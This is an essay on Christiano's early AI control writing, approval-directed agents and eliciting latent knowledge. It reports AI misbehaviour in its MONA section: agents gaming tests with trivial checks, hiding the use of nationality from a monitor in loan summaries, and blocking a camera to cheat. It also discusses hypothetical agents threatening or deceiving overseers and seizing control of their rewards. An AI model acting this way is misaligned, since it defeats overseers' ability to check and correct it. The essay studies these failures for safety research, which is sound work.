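# Paul Christiano on Unsupervised Learning and AI Control

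## What the post argues

Paul Christiano is a theoretical computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users want. According to Filan (2021), he received a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, did alignment research at OpenAI, where he came to run the language model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center. Earlier, in the mid-2010s, he kept a Medium blog about "AI control". This was his early term for alignment, though it has since come to mean restraining systems that may be misaligned. In an index of the posts, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he describes them as "Speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems" and credits a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

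*Unsupervised learning and AI control* is one of Christiano's shorter posts, and the website Arbital has a copy. He probably wrote it in 2015, because he quotes remarks that Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made in May 2014 and says they are from "last year". Christiano argues that people working on AI control should work with systems that learn from feedback on their performance. They should assume that such systems can get good at tasks somebody can score, but assume nothing strong about what goes on inside them. In particular, they should not count on unsupervised learning to supply human concepts for stating goals.

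### Learning with and without a score

Machine learning around 2015 was mostly supervised learning. People label examples, such as photographs marked with the objects in them, and the program adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the labels. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, perhaps in a game, and receives a score for how well it did. Unsupervised learning uses no labels. Christiano quotes Yann LeCun, whose remarks FastML collected in *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, describing its aim as discovering the internal structure of data and the dependencies among its variables. He also quotes LeCun's remark that everyone agreed the future lay in unsupervised learning. He leaves out LeCun's concession that the recent successes in image and speech recognition were purely supervised and that few in the field thought they had found a good unsupervised method, although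 it would have helped his argument.

Christiano uses "reinforcement learning" more broadly than usual, for anything that optimises an objective defined by external feedback, including a supervised image labeller. "Feedback learning" is a less confusing name for this category.

"Unsupervised" is also ambiguous, and the argument depends on separating two things it covers. Some of the abilities called unsupervised are tasks with a score. For example, a video predictor sees some frames and assigns probabilities to what comes next, and its prediction can then be scored against the actual next frame. If the model gave probability *p* to what happened, training can push down −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. This score requires no labels. The Register (2016) reported LeCun setting the goal in these terms, as a machine that can predict any part of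 its input from what it has observed. Density estimation, or learning how probable each possible piece of data is, works the same way. Semi-supervised learning supplements a few labels with a large body of unlabelled data, and the labels still provide the score.

Christiano puts all of these on the feedback side. (The Arbital copy has a small hole here: he explains what he means by "broadly construed", but the phrase occurs nowhere earlier in the text. Presumably a few words about reinforcement learning, broadly construed, dropped out.)

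He distinguishes this from a hope he often heard from researchers, that sophisticated AI systems will discover many of the concepts people use to reason about the world. The researchers hope these concepts will be precise enough, close enough to the human ones and in the right format for a designer to use them directly in giving commands or specifying goals. This is attractive because a system that learns from a score pursues whatever earns the score, which is at best an approximation of what its designers care about. If the model already contained a good concept of, say, a person being well off, the designers could use that concept to specify the goal instead of relying on the approximation.

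But the training scores only the predictions, not the concept, so a predictor can do very well with any internal representation that predicts correctly. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates this with AIXI-tl, an idealised agent whose hypotheses about its surroundings are all the programs below a certain length and running time. Some of those programs will predict its sense data successfully, but there is no general way to find "diamonds" inside an arbitrary one of them, and so no obvious way to make the agent pursue diamonds.

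### Why plan around feedback

Christiano thinks that nobody has much idea what future unsupervised learning will look like, and that specific assumptions about it are likely to be wrong. Such assumptions also tend to be imprecise and intuitive, which makes them hard to argue with or check. His best single model of future unsupervised learning is the unsupervised learning of the time, which he regards as mostly good prediction plus semi-supervised learning. This fits fairly well with LeCun's standard, in the answers that FastML collected, that features meant for a predictive model should be judged by how that model performs. Ignorance about future methods is a reason not to rely on the hoped-for concepts yet, which is all Christiano asks, though it is not evidence that they will fail to appear.

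He then argues for studying existing techniques, because people understand them better than unknown ones and can run experiments on them, and because this work will matter most if AI control becomes important surprisingly soon. In the previous post on the blog, *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano spells out this case and recommends looking for "scalable" approaches, which keep working as well or better as AI becomes more capable. A method that relies on users to understand an agent's behaviour and rate it afterwards might work well today but become unreliable when users can no longer understand the behaviour. He therefore thinks researchers should get methods working on present systems, then adopt gradually more pessimistic assumptions as they solve the easier versions of the problem.

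There are many objections to this approach, and Christiano raises a good number of them himself. He does not expect the control problem to matter soon, or to arise in systems that use only the techniques popular when he wrote the post, so work that assumes otherwise may turn out to be irrelevant. He replies that researchers who aim at far-future systems also have to guess what those systems will look like, and those guesses seem to him at least as doubtful. He considers the two approaches roughly comparable in this respect, and prefers working with current techniques because it allows experiments.

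Christiano also argues that if the problem arrives decades later, a larger and better-informed community will have worked on it by then, so anything done in 2015 will matter less. He thought at the time that no more than a handful of full-time equivalents were working on the most promising problems. Defenders of foundational research answer that some progress is serial, meaning that one result has to wait for another, so adding people later can't make up for a late start. Christiano accepts the logic but says that even an infinitely strong version of this argument only cancels the advantage of a larger future community. If the problem arrives late, researchers will still have had more years to work on it and better tools.

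One objection is that someone who had followed this advice a few decades earlier would have worked on controlling expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, and the results would be of little use now. Christiano replies that this sounds pretty good to him, because the choice should be judged by how likely it seemed back then that such techniques would scale far past human level. He thinks 10% would have been quite a pessimistic estimate, and that even 10% is a huge consideration. By comparison, a ten-year head start on foundational questions seems to him to be worth little, since later researchers could catch up with some extra work.

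This is the weakest part of the argument. The 10% is a guess with no derivation, and Christiano admits that he does not know which of several intuitions really divides him from his critics. But his advice does not depend on the estimate, because people can test methods only on systems they have, whatever the odds were for expert systems.

The remaining reason is that feedback methods would probably stay relevant even if unsupervised learning became dominant. They might survive as one technique among many, or play a part in the internal organisation of powerful systems. Some unsupervised methods are built from feedback learners with cleverly designed objectives. In generative adversarial modelling, for instance, one network produces imitations of the training examples while another is trained to tell them from the real ones, and each network's score depends on the other's performance. Other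 methods learn a representation from unlabelled data but produce useful behaviour only after supervised fine-tuning, a sequence developers later used to build chatbots.

LeCun gave an example of this from his own lab. His group trained a pedestrian detector on a fairly small dataset labeled only for whether a pedestrian was present. Unsupervised pretraining improved the detector a great deal, but the labels still determined what it should count as a pedestrian.

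### A classifier that looks for people

Christiano gives a similar example, in which a learner is trained to recognise which scenes contain humans. To predict how it will behave as it gets more capable, he would look at the training process, the objective, and what behaviour does best on that objective. If the objective is to reproduce human labels, more sophisticated systems should converge on those labels.

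A system trained to predict human labels also learns to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. If they regularly take shop mannequins for people and miss anyone standing in deep shadow, a perfect predictor of their labels will do the same. Making the learner smarter does not help, because it only gets better at predicting what the labellers would write down. The alternative hope is that an unsupervised system would identify which scenes "really" contain humans, even where the labellers are wrong or nobody could get a label. Christiano recommends against assuming this until people know more about unsupervised learning.

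The advantage of feedback learning in this example is only that one can say in advance what it will converge to, including any errors. That matters more for messier concepts, such as Christiano's examples of "good" and "what Hugh wants" (Hugh is his stock name for the user). A feedback-trained system will get better at predicting how a human would label the data. It is unclear what the unsupervised system would do, and he doesn't think anyone should count on the result being good. In his own designs, he accepts feedback learning's reliance on human judgement and tries to make that judgement worth predicting. For example, his approval-directed agents choose the action they predict an overseer would rate highest.

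The prediction about convergence needs a qualification. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier learned to distinguish types of bugs on his laboratory's microscope slides with remarkable accuracy, but it was using the size of the bubbles in the slides. The laboratory had made the slides for different bugs on different days, and the bubbles varied with the day. The classifier matched the labels without learning anything about bugs. It would presumably have gone wrong on slides from a new day, and only fresh labels would have revealed the errors. A learner's objective is a good guide to what it does where the scoring continues, but a much weaker guide to what it does elsewhere. The post does not discuss this.

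### How far the advice goes

Christiano expects significant advances in unsupervised learning and expects them to matter for AI control. He calls his claim methodological. It concerns how to do useful research now, and he is not making a strong prediction about where machine learning is heading.

Christiano says the prospect of better unsupervised learning should make people more optimistic about AI control, but he doubts that this should change what they do. A modest rise in optimism has little effect on a research plan unless the researcher starts out very pessimistic or ends up very optimistic, and he thinks neither attitude is justified.

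He does assume that future systems will eventually use data with superhuman efficiency. He expects them to understand concepts well enough to learn new words quickly, or to do zero-shot learning, which means handling a task without having seen examples of it. But he objects to more detailed assumptions about which features a system will learn. A system may well have rich concepts, but it remains an open question whether a designer can find the one for "human" and rely on it.

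Christiano thinks studying unsupervised learning directly could help and might even prove very useful. But it was already a popular research topic, so one more researcher who cared about control would add little. He wants people to watch the field and adjust as firmer predictions become possible.

### The AI researchers and MIRI

Two groups disagreed with Christiano, from opposite directions. The AI researchers he talked to strongly expected progress in unsupervised learning to resolve many of the worries about AI control. They thought users would give instructions in ordinary language, and the systems would understand and carry them out. Christiano calls this a very reasonable hypothesis and counts the researchers' opinion as important evidence for it, but he was not persuaded that it was much more likely than not. He doubted that most of them had thought about it in detail, and he wasn't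 sure that they themselves considered it that likely.

Christiano writes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, mostly took the opposite view. MIRI held that unsupervised learning would definitely not solve these problems by default, but its agenda included several problems whose solution would make unsupervised learning work for specifying goals. He also thought most people there felt that humanity was probably doomed if it was stuck with the reinforcement learning of the day, though he labels this an unconfirmed impression from informal conversations.

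MIRI's own texts bear out much of this. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, do list the four problems that Christiano names:

- Ontology identification: given goals stated in one set of concepts, find what they refer to inside a model of the world that may use another.
- Multi-level world-models: build models from sense data that describe the world at several levels, as people do when they think about tables and not atoms.
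- Ambiguity identification: notice which questions the training data leave open, and ask the operators about them.
- Operator modelling: model the human operators well enough to extract their preferences.

But these are only part of the agenda, most of which concerns how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, and how to build one that accepts correction. Christiano's summary is a fair description of MIRI's work on goals, but it would be misleading as a summary of the whole agenda.

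In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) illustrates MIRI's worry about concepts inside a model. Programmers want a system to produce diamond. They label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they hard-code a tool that finds atoms in the system's model. Then the system adopts a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, and the tool finds no atoms. Every outcome is then equally worthless under the system's best theory, so its choices depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist. Learning more about the world has stopped the system from pursuing its intended goal. Christiano avoids relying on learned representations for much the same reason, whereas MIRI concluded that someone should solve the problem.

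Soares also replies to the AI researchers that understanding an instruction does not make a system want to follow it. Similarly, people worked out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives.

The pessimism about feedback learning that Christiano reports does appear in published work, though without the word "doomed". Soares and Fallenstein write that punishing a reinforcement learner for trying to seize control would only teach it to "deceive and mollify the programmers" until it gained a decisive advantage. Soares says that a sufficiently intelligent system of this kind behaves as intended only until it can control its own reward. Both passages are about agents that maximise a reward. Christiano uses "reinforcement" broadly enough to include a classifier that fits labels, and it is much less obvious that the objection applies there.

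The two sides disagreed more deeply about which systems to study than about concepts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory to come first, and used computer chess as their example. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, a search through the tree of possible moves. It was far too slow to run in full, but it showed what a practical program had to approximate. MIRI wanted the same kind of foundation for general intelligence before anyone trusted a powerful system. Christiano preferred to start from the messy systems that people could already build. His approach has the advantage if those systems turn out to be the ones that matter, because it has already dealt with them, but MIRI's is better if safety depends on understanding that no experiment on weak systems can provide.

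MIRI moved some way towards Christiano's position. By 2016 it had a second agenda, the one by Taylor and colleagues, about systems qualitatively similar to modern machine learning. They credit Christiano with seeding many of the initial ideas, and they still call the older agenda valuable. They also return to the problem of identifying what is "really" there, using a sandwich as the example where Christiano used humans. An AI system learns to put food in a room from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food is present. A printed picture of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a trick played on the person would together produce the same readings as a real sandwich.

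Their tentative remedy uses prediction. The system learns a compact description φ(*S*) of each state *S* of the world, chosen to help predict future observations. Each state is then scored by how close φ(*S*) is to φ(*G*), where *G* is a state in which there is certainly a sandwich. The printed picture should now score badly, because it stops looking like a sandwich once the camera moves. But if the system plugs its sensors into a virtual world that produces the same future observations as a real sandwich, φ may be the same in both cases. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change only slowly over time, so that the system could not get a good score by suddenly jumping into the virtual world, and say that the idea needs more work before anyone can state it formally.

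## Choosing actions by predicting human approval

Christiano's best-known design for using a predictor is the approval-directed agent. He described it in 2014, before the post on unsupervised learning, in a piece preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. The piece describes an overseer, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give that action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action *a* with the highest expected rating, E[*R*(*a*)], where *R*(*a*) is Hugh's considered rating of *a* on a scale from 0 to 1.

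Arthur predicts Hugh's opinion of an action, which may differ from how good the action really is. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh would think good after long study, even if there were a better move that Hugh would never appreciate. Christiano accepts that the weaker of the two limits how good a decision can be, since an action has to look good to both of them.

Hugh might still want such a machine, because most of the rating is hypothetical. He can spend the day on the beach while Arthur acts on predictions of his ratings. The imagined Hugh can also spend hours, with help from assistants and powerful computers, on a decision Arthur must make in a fraction of a second. He can judge very small steps too, such as which branch of the game tree a chess program should explore next. Christiano thinks billions of small, carefully judged decisions could add up to a system much smarter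 than Hugh. Arthur could then help Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

If Arthur learns from examples, the real Hugh has to supply some ratings. Arthur's predictions can then be scored against those ratings, so this is feedback learning in Christiano's broad sense.

### Three ways to specify Hugh's approval

Christiano didn't know what a sophisticated AI system would look like, so he imagined a black box that does the hard work and asked what kind of input it might accept.

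In the easiest case, the box assigns a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The designer asks it how Hugh would rate action *a* from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. A simple loop repeats the question for every action and picks the one with the highest expected rating. To replace Hugh with a wiser overseer, the designer only has to change the question.

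At the opposite extreme, the box handles only perfectly precise statements, such as "algorithm A returns output *y* on input *x*". The designer has to define Hugh's considered approval as a computation. Christiano had written some definitions of this kind. He was hesitant about them, but found it promising that any progress was possible in such an extreme case.

He considered a third case even harder. In this case, the box is a function learner, which predicts the label of a new example from labelled ones. It gets no definition of approval in words or symbols, only the ratings Hugh has entered.

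These cases differ in how many concepts the machine shares with its designers. A system that understands ordinary language shares all of them, while one that understands only mathematics shares the most primitive ones. A function learner may have rich concepts of its own, but the designer has no way to refer to them. Christiano expected real systems to share some human concepts, with varying reliability. The same uncertainty led him, in the unsupervised-learning post, to advise against counting on human concepts. Approval-direction makes this uncertainty less of a problem, because Hugh can rate actions without anyone defining "good". One of Christiano's three main concerns about the design was whether examples are enough, or whether the agent and its programmers need a shared vocabulary first. He was "cautiously optimistic" about it.

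In the first version of the post, Christiano was more doubtful about building Arthur through a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and selects them by their behaviour. He argued that there is little data on approval and that the designer has no control over what goes on inside the selected agent. An agent that earned high ratings in tests might also behave differently elsewhere.

He later withdrew this conclusion in added notes, writing that powerful black-box search, or stochastic gradient descent, could probably produce approval-directed agents. (Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps that reduce its error.) He also wrote that the design could target systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, and that this most resembled learning from examples. That had been the interface he felt least comfortable with, and it was now the main one. This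 change fits his advice to plan around feedback, but it doesn't remove the problems he had listed. His stated priority was to handle this setting or identify the exact obstacles to doing so.

### Why Arthur leaves the ratings alone

In the version that learns from examples, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted approval at each time step, then records its next sensor readings. At any time, Hugh can rate any action for any earlier step, including actions Arthur didn't take. Arthur then updates its predictions.

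If Arthur is smart enough, it will work out that "approval" means whatever rating Hugh eventually types in. AIXI, the idealised agent that maximises its future reward, would then have a reason to take control of the ratings, because it compares the futures its actions would lead to, and a future in which it controls the ratings has a very high reward. Arthur instead starts from one forecast of what will happen and predicts how Hugh will rate each action in that forecast, so an action doesn't score higher because it would make Hugh more generous later.

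Suppose one of the available actions is to threaten Hugh until he enters a 1. If Arthur doesn't expect to do this, it predicts that Hugh, unthreatened, would rate the threat near 0, so it doesn't make it. But if Arthur did expect to make the threat, it would predict that a frightened Hugh would enter a 1, and so it would make the threat. Christiano notes that the predictions depend on what Arthur expects itself to do. He also describes a pathological case in which a stranger gets the chance to enter false ratings only because Arthur, expecting those ratings, has already changed its behaviour. So Arthur has no incentive to bring about favourable ratings later, but its predictions could still settle on a bad outcome. Christiano would not have used this version where the stakes were high.

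### A bridge that might collapse

Predicting approval correctly is not enough if Hugh rates actions carelessly. In Christiano's example, Arthur could drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will.

Suppose Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. If the bridge is sound, crossing gets 1 and taking a detour gets 0. If the bridge is going to collapse, the ratings are reversed. The expected ratings are then:

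- crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Arthur drives across because that action is most likely to be the best, and the ratings contain no information about how bad a collapse would be.

One remedy is for Hugh to make his ratings reflect how good or bad the outcomes are. For example (the numbers are not Christiano's), he could rate a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. He would do so for any detour rating above 0.99, which means Hugh has to deduct less than a hundredth as much for needless caution as for a collapse.

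Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to rate actions by how sensible they are given what Arthur knows, and to approve of crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies. But the second requires Hugh to understand what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering, which gets harder as Arthur gets smarter.

### Failing gracefully

Christiano claims that approval-direction "fails gracefully", meaning that small mistakes in setting it up produce a poor assistant rather than an enemy. He imagines an apathetic Hugh who only glances at proposed actions. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might pursue that goal aggressively and hide that it was doing so. An agent trained on this Hugh's ratings would just be half-hearted, and Hugh would soon notice, unless he deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake.

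This seems too optimistic about lazy raters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a tired overseer who approves plans quickly as long as the reasons given for them are fluent. If developers optimise the system for approval, they reward whatever gets past such an overseer, which can weaken oversight further. The paper presents this loop only as a possibility, but it could arise without malice from anyone and without Hugh deliberately approving of concealment. Christiano could answer that Arthur should predict the ratings of a Hugh who has thought at length. That answer is strongest when the designer can describe such a Hugh in a sentence, and weaker when the system learns from examples, because it then learns from the ratings people actually give.

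In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano extends the claim about errors to a wider family of designs. Besides approval-directed agents, the family includes imitation learners, which do what they predict a person would do, and narrow value learners, which take the actions the user would prefer them to take. All of them work from the user's short-term preferences about what to do next. A chess player's preference for castling is narrow, wanting to win the game is broader, and wanting to live a fulfilling life is broader still. Christiano admits he can't say exactly where "narrow" ends or which difference matters.

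Christiano argues that this approach is robust because even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed. A model of Hugh can be wrong in many ways and still lead an agent to ask him what to do and not manipulate him. Christiano pictures the right behaviour surrounded by a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviours, all of which lead to the same place in the long run. The drawback is that these agents have only as much foresight as their users, who need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their machines, though he thinks it would be fine if a person took a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI system makes in seconds.

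Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that a predictor of humans might learn the generalisation that people take, and approve of, actions that maximise expected utility. According to Christiano's account of the objection, in a comment preserved on Arbital, the predictor would have to fill in a notion of utility that would not quite match theirs. It might then kill the users because that was the best action by the utility function it had learned. Christiano replied that this would be an objectively bad prediction, and that a human would find it comically bad. He thought the question was how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He conceded that noticing this may look easy to us only because we are humans predicting other humans.

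In a longer exchange with Yudkowsky on similar questions, Christiano argued that mistakes about what people want usually don't produce a system that intelligently pursues alien goals, and that nobody needs a subtle theory of human values to predict that Hugh won't order his own death. Yudkowsky disagreed. When Christiano added that a disaster would require a prediction that seems obviously and badly wrong, Yudkowsky asked to whom it would seem so. He described ten barrels that a person can look into and the machine can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, and the machine predicts "red" again. This seems like an absurd mistake to the person, but it was a reasonable inference from the machine's data.

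The two also disagreed about how much to leave to learning. One of their examples was an instruction to paint all cars pink. In Arbital's copy of the discussion, Christiano has the user judge a plan partly by how well it paints cars and partly by whether it has huge side effects. He would have people reject plans with such side effects, so that the agent learns to avoid them. His critic did not expect the agent to learn this easily, and wanted researchers to solve such problems directly.

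Ryan Carey raised a different problem in a comment on the act-based post. He was willing to accept Christiano's picture for actions within the range of what people normally do. But an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action may leave that range and find an extreme, catastrophic option that scores well and that nobody foresaw. Suppose that one possible action in 100,000 is a disaster that the predictor wrongly rates at 1, and that no harmless action gets more than 0.98. An agent that picks actions at random will choose a disaster about once in 100,000 tries, but an agent that picks the highest-rated of a million actions will almost always choose one.

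I put more weight on Carey's comment than on the original objection. Christiano is probably right that a decent predictor will not expect Hugh to approve of a plan described as killing him. But Arthur's rule favours actions with high predicted ratings, so it also favours bad actions that the predictor has overrated. Even a perfect predictor would not remove the difficulty, since Hugh himself may approve of something harmful that he doesn't understand. Christiano's answer was to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed as well, so that it would not look for Hugh's errors. He did not know whether anyone could build an intelligent agent that way without it also becoming goal-directed, and thought this was probably the most important question to follow up.

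### MONA

The closest modern experiments are in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". *MONA* briefly credits Christiano in its related-work section, saying that approval-directed agents set out "a similar conceptual target" that the new method formalises and makes testable.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through a series of steps that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent at each step *i* to maximise

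*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + the expected sum of all later rewards,

where *s*ᵢ is the current state and *a*ᵢ the action. If an early step sets up a profitable cheat, the later reward reinforces that step. MONA trains each step only on

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent still learns to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Unlike Arthur, the agent may also receive a reward from its surroundings, and it learns to act well without predicting a rating for every option.

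Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small environments. In the first, the agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second model checks whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem. The prompt tells the agent to be a bad programmer, because the model was already too good at these problems to improve with training. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but scored higher on proper tests it had never seen.

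The second environment concerns loans. The model first summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. Since a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, an agent that doesn't use nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored above this while hardly ever triggering the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones with the same finances. The MONA agent scored close to the 0.4 maximum, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its decisions.

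The third is a toy grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent should push one box into a hole. A camera then detects the box and ends the episode. A cheating agent blocks the camera with a box and then pushes both boxes in. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that, in the data Farquhar and colleagues released, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did what its designers intended 7.7% of the time. The figures for MONA were 0% and 99.9%.

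These results depend on where the approval comes from. In another loan experiment, the researchers based approval of a summary on the decision that a frozen copy of a model made from it. The agent learned to steer the frozen model through the tone of the summary, and the cheating returned. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turned out. This counts against one detail of Christiano's proposal, that Hugh could use "the benefit of hindsight". If Hugh rated early steps by their apparent results, he would reward the ones that set up a successful deception.

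MONA doesn't remove every reason to manipulate the overseer either. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their model of its incentives, the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. But it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making a person think the action will turn out well. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that looks up the expected test answers.

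MONA can also make an agent less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. The method can still do better than copying an expert. If the approval accurately measures how well the expert would do from the position that follows each action, the resulting agent earns at least as much reward as the expert from every state. This gives some support to Christiano's hope that approval-directed agents can be useful without an extremely powerful overseer, although it assumes very accurate approval. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they thought developers could still detect and patch.

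In the original Camera Dropbox experiments, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended, sometimes with random noise added. Heath came closer to Arthur's situation by learning approval from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to the cheat, and the difference between them served as the approval. The best of these runs showed no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each configuration once. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has little opportunity to cheat, so it remains unclear whether learned approval prevented cheating or just failed to teach the agent much.

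## Getting human concepts out of a predictive model

Christiano guessed that future unsupervised learning would look much like that of 2015, which he saw as mostly good prediction. This guess has held up well. Developers pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge amount of text, then shape its behaviour with examples and feedback, an arrangement the post had mentioned as a special case. Christiano also helped to develop the feedback stage. In 2017 he and five colleagues published a method in which people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and a model learns to predict which clip they prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward for reinforcement learning. Developers later used similar methods on language models.

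Both stages still matter a great deal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, tracks that intelligence with log-perplexity, the average prediction score −log *p* over the tokens of a text the model has not seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own figures and pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to write code, solve science problems and act as helpful and honest assistants.

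The balance between the stages has shifted back and forth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 predict almost equally well, though they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The timing fits Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which reports that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

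Prediction has since started to improve again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before that. The test text was a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the exact ratio may not mean much. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rises about half as fast as the overall trend, but is unsure whether this also holds for the leading closed models.

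Christiano defines feedback learning broadly enough to include both stages, so his advice to plan around it suits the systems that were later built. That breadth also made his forecast unlikely to turn out wrong.

The AI researchers who disagreed with Christiano were also partly right, because current models are good at understanding and carrying out instructions in ordinary language. But people can usually check whether a model has followed an instruction, for example by running a program they asked for, and developers can turn such checks into training feedback. Getting a model to report something true that nobody can check is much harder, and this is where a designer would most want to use the model's own concepts.

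### The Klingon problem

In 2020 Christiano used translation to illustrate the difficulty. He imagined developers training a language model on plenty of English and Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, with no translated passages and nobody who speaks both. The model becomes fluent in each language, and in some sense it has learned enough to translate a Klingon sentence into English, or at least to explain that some word means a small animal, probably a bit like a frog. But training has rewarded it only for predicting text in each language, and nobody can score a translation.

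Human feedback doesn't provide a score, since a rater who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two English explanations is better. Christiano also considered debate, in which two models argue and a person judges. Suppose one model claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". The evidence is spread thinly over every passage that contains the word, and to interpret any one passage the debaters must already agree about the rest of it. The models also might not be able to produce the evidence, just as someone who translates well from Spanish doesn't remember all the texts that gave them their feel for a word.

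In the discussion that followed, someone suggested giving the model a sentence about researchers analysing a Klingon phrase and having it fill in their conclusion about what the phrase roughly means. Christiano replied that a smart model would at best predict what human researchers would conclude after studying Klingon, so people would learn nothing they couldn't have worked out themselves.

More knowledgeable raters would help for a while, because most of the knowledge in language models in 2020 came from people. Christiano expected later models to learn things no person knows, for instance by writing code and seeing what works. Such a model might express a good feeling about a business plan. Users who ignored it could fall behind their competitors, while users who trusted it could oversee it only by looking at the results.

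His own idea was to train a helper model that assists a person in predicting Klingon text. The helper would be scored on how well the person then predicts, so the text itself would supply the feedback. Ideally the helper would explain what the words mean. But it could score just as well if it were another copy of the Klingon predictor and told the person what comes next. To rule this out, designers would have to specify in advance which kinds of helper are plausible, and Christiano had no credible way to do that. He called the idea a vague hope and said problems like this one justified MIRI's scepticism about aligning systems built with machine learning.

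### What the model knows and what a person would say

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the general problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has learned. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the report's central distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would infer from the limited evidence they can see. The human simulator has the same problem as the post's scene classifier, which reproduces its labellers' mistakes however capable it becomes.

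Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. One of their examples is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs, all correctly (the numbers are illustrative). A capable model that reports its beliefs can score 1,000, but so can one that predicts what the engineer would say, so the feedback gives no reason to prefer either. The two models will disagree only later, on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer had mislabelled 20 of the programs in some predictable way, the honest model would score 980 and the model predicting the engineer would still score 1,000.

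Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem for each case. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally is a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce a simulator.

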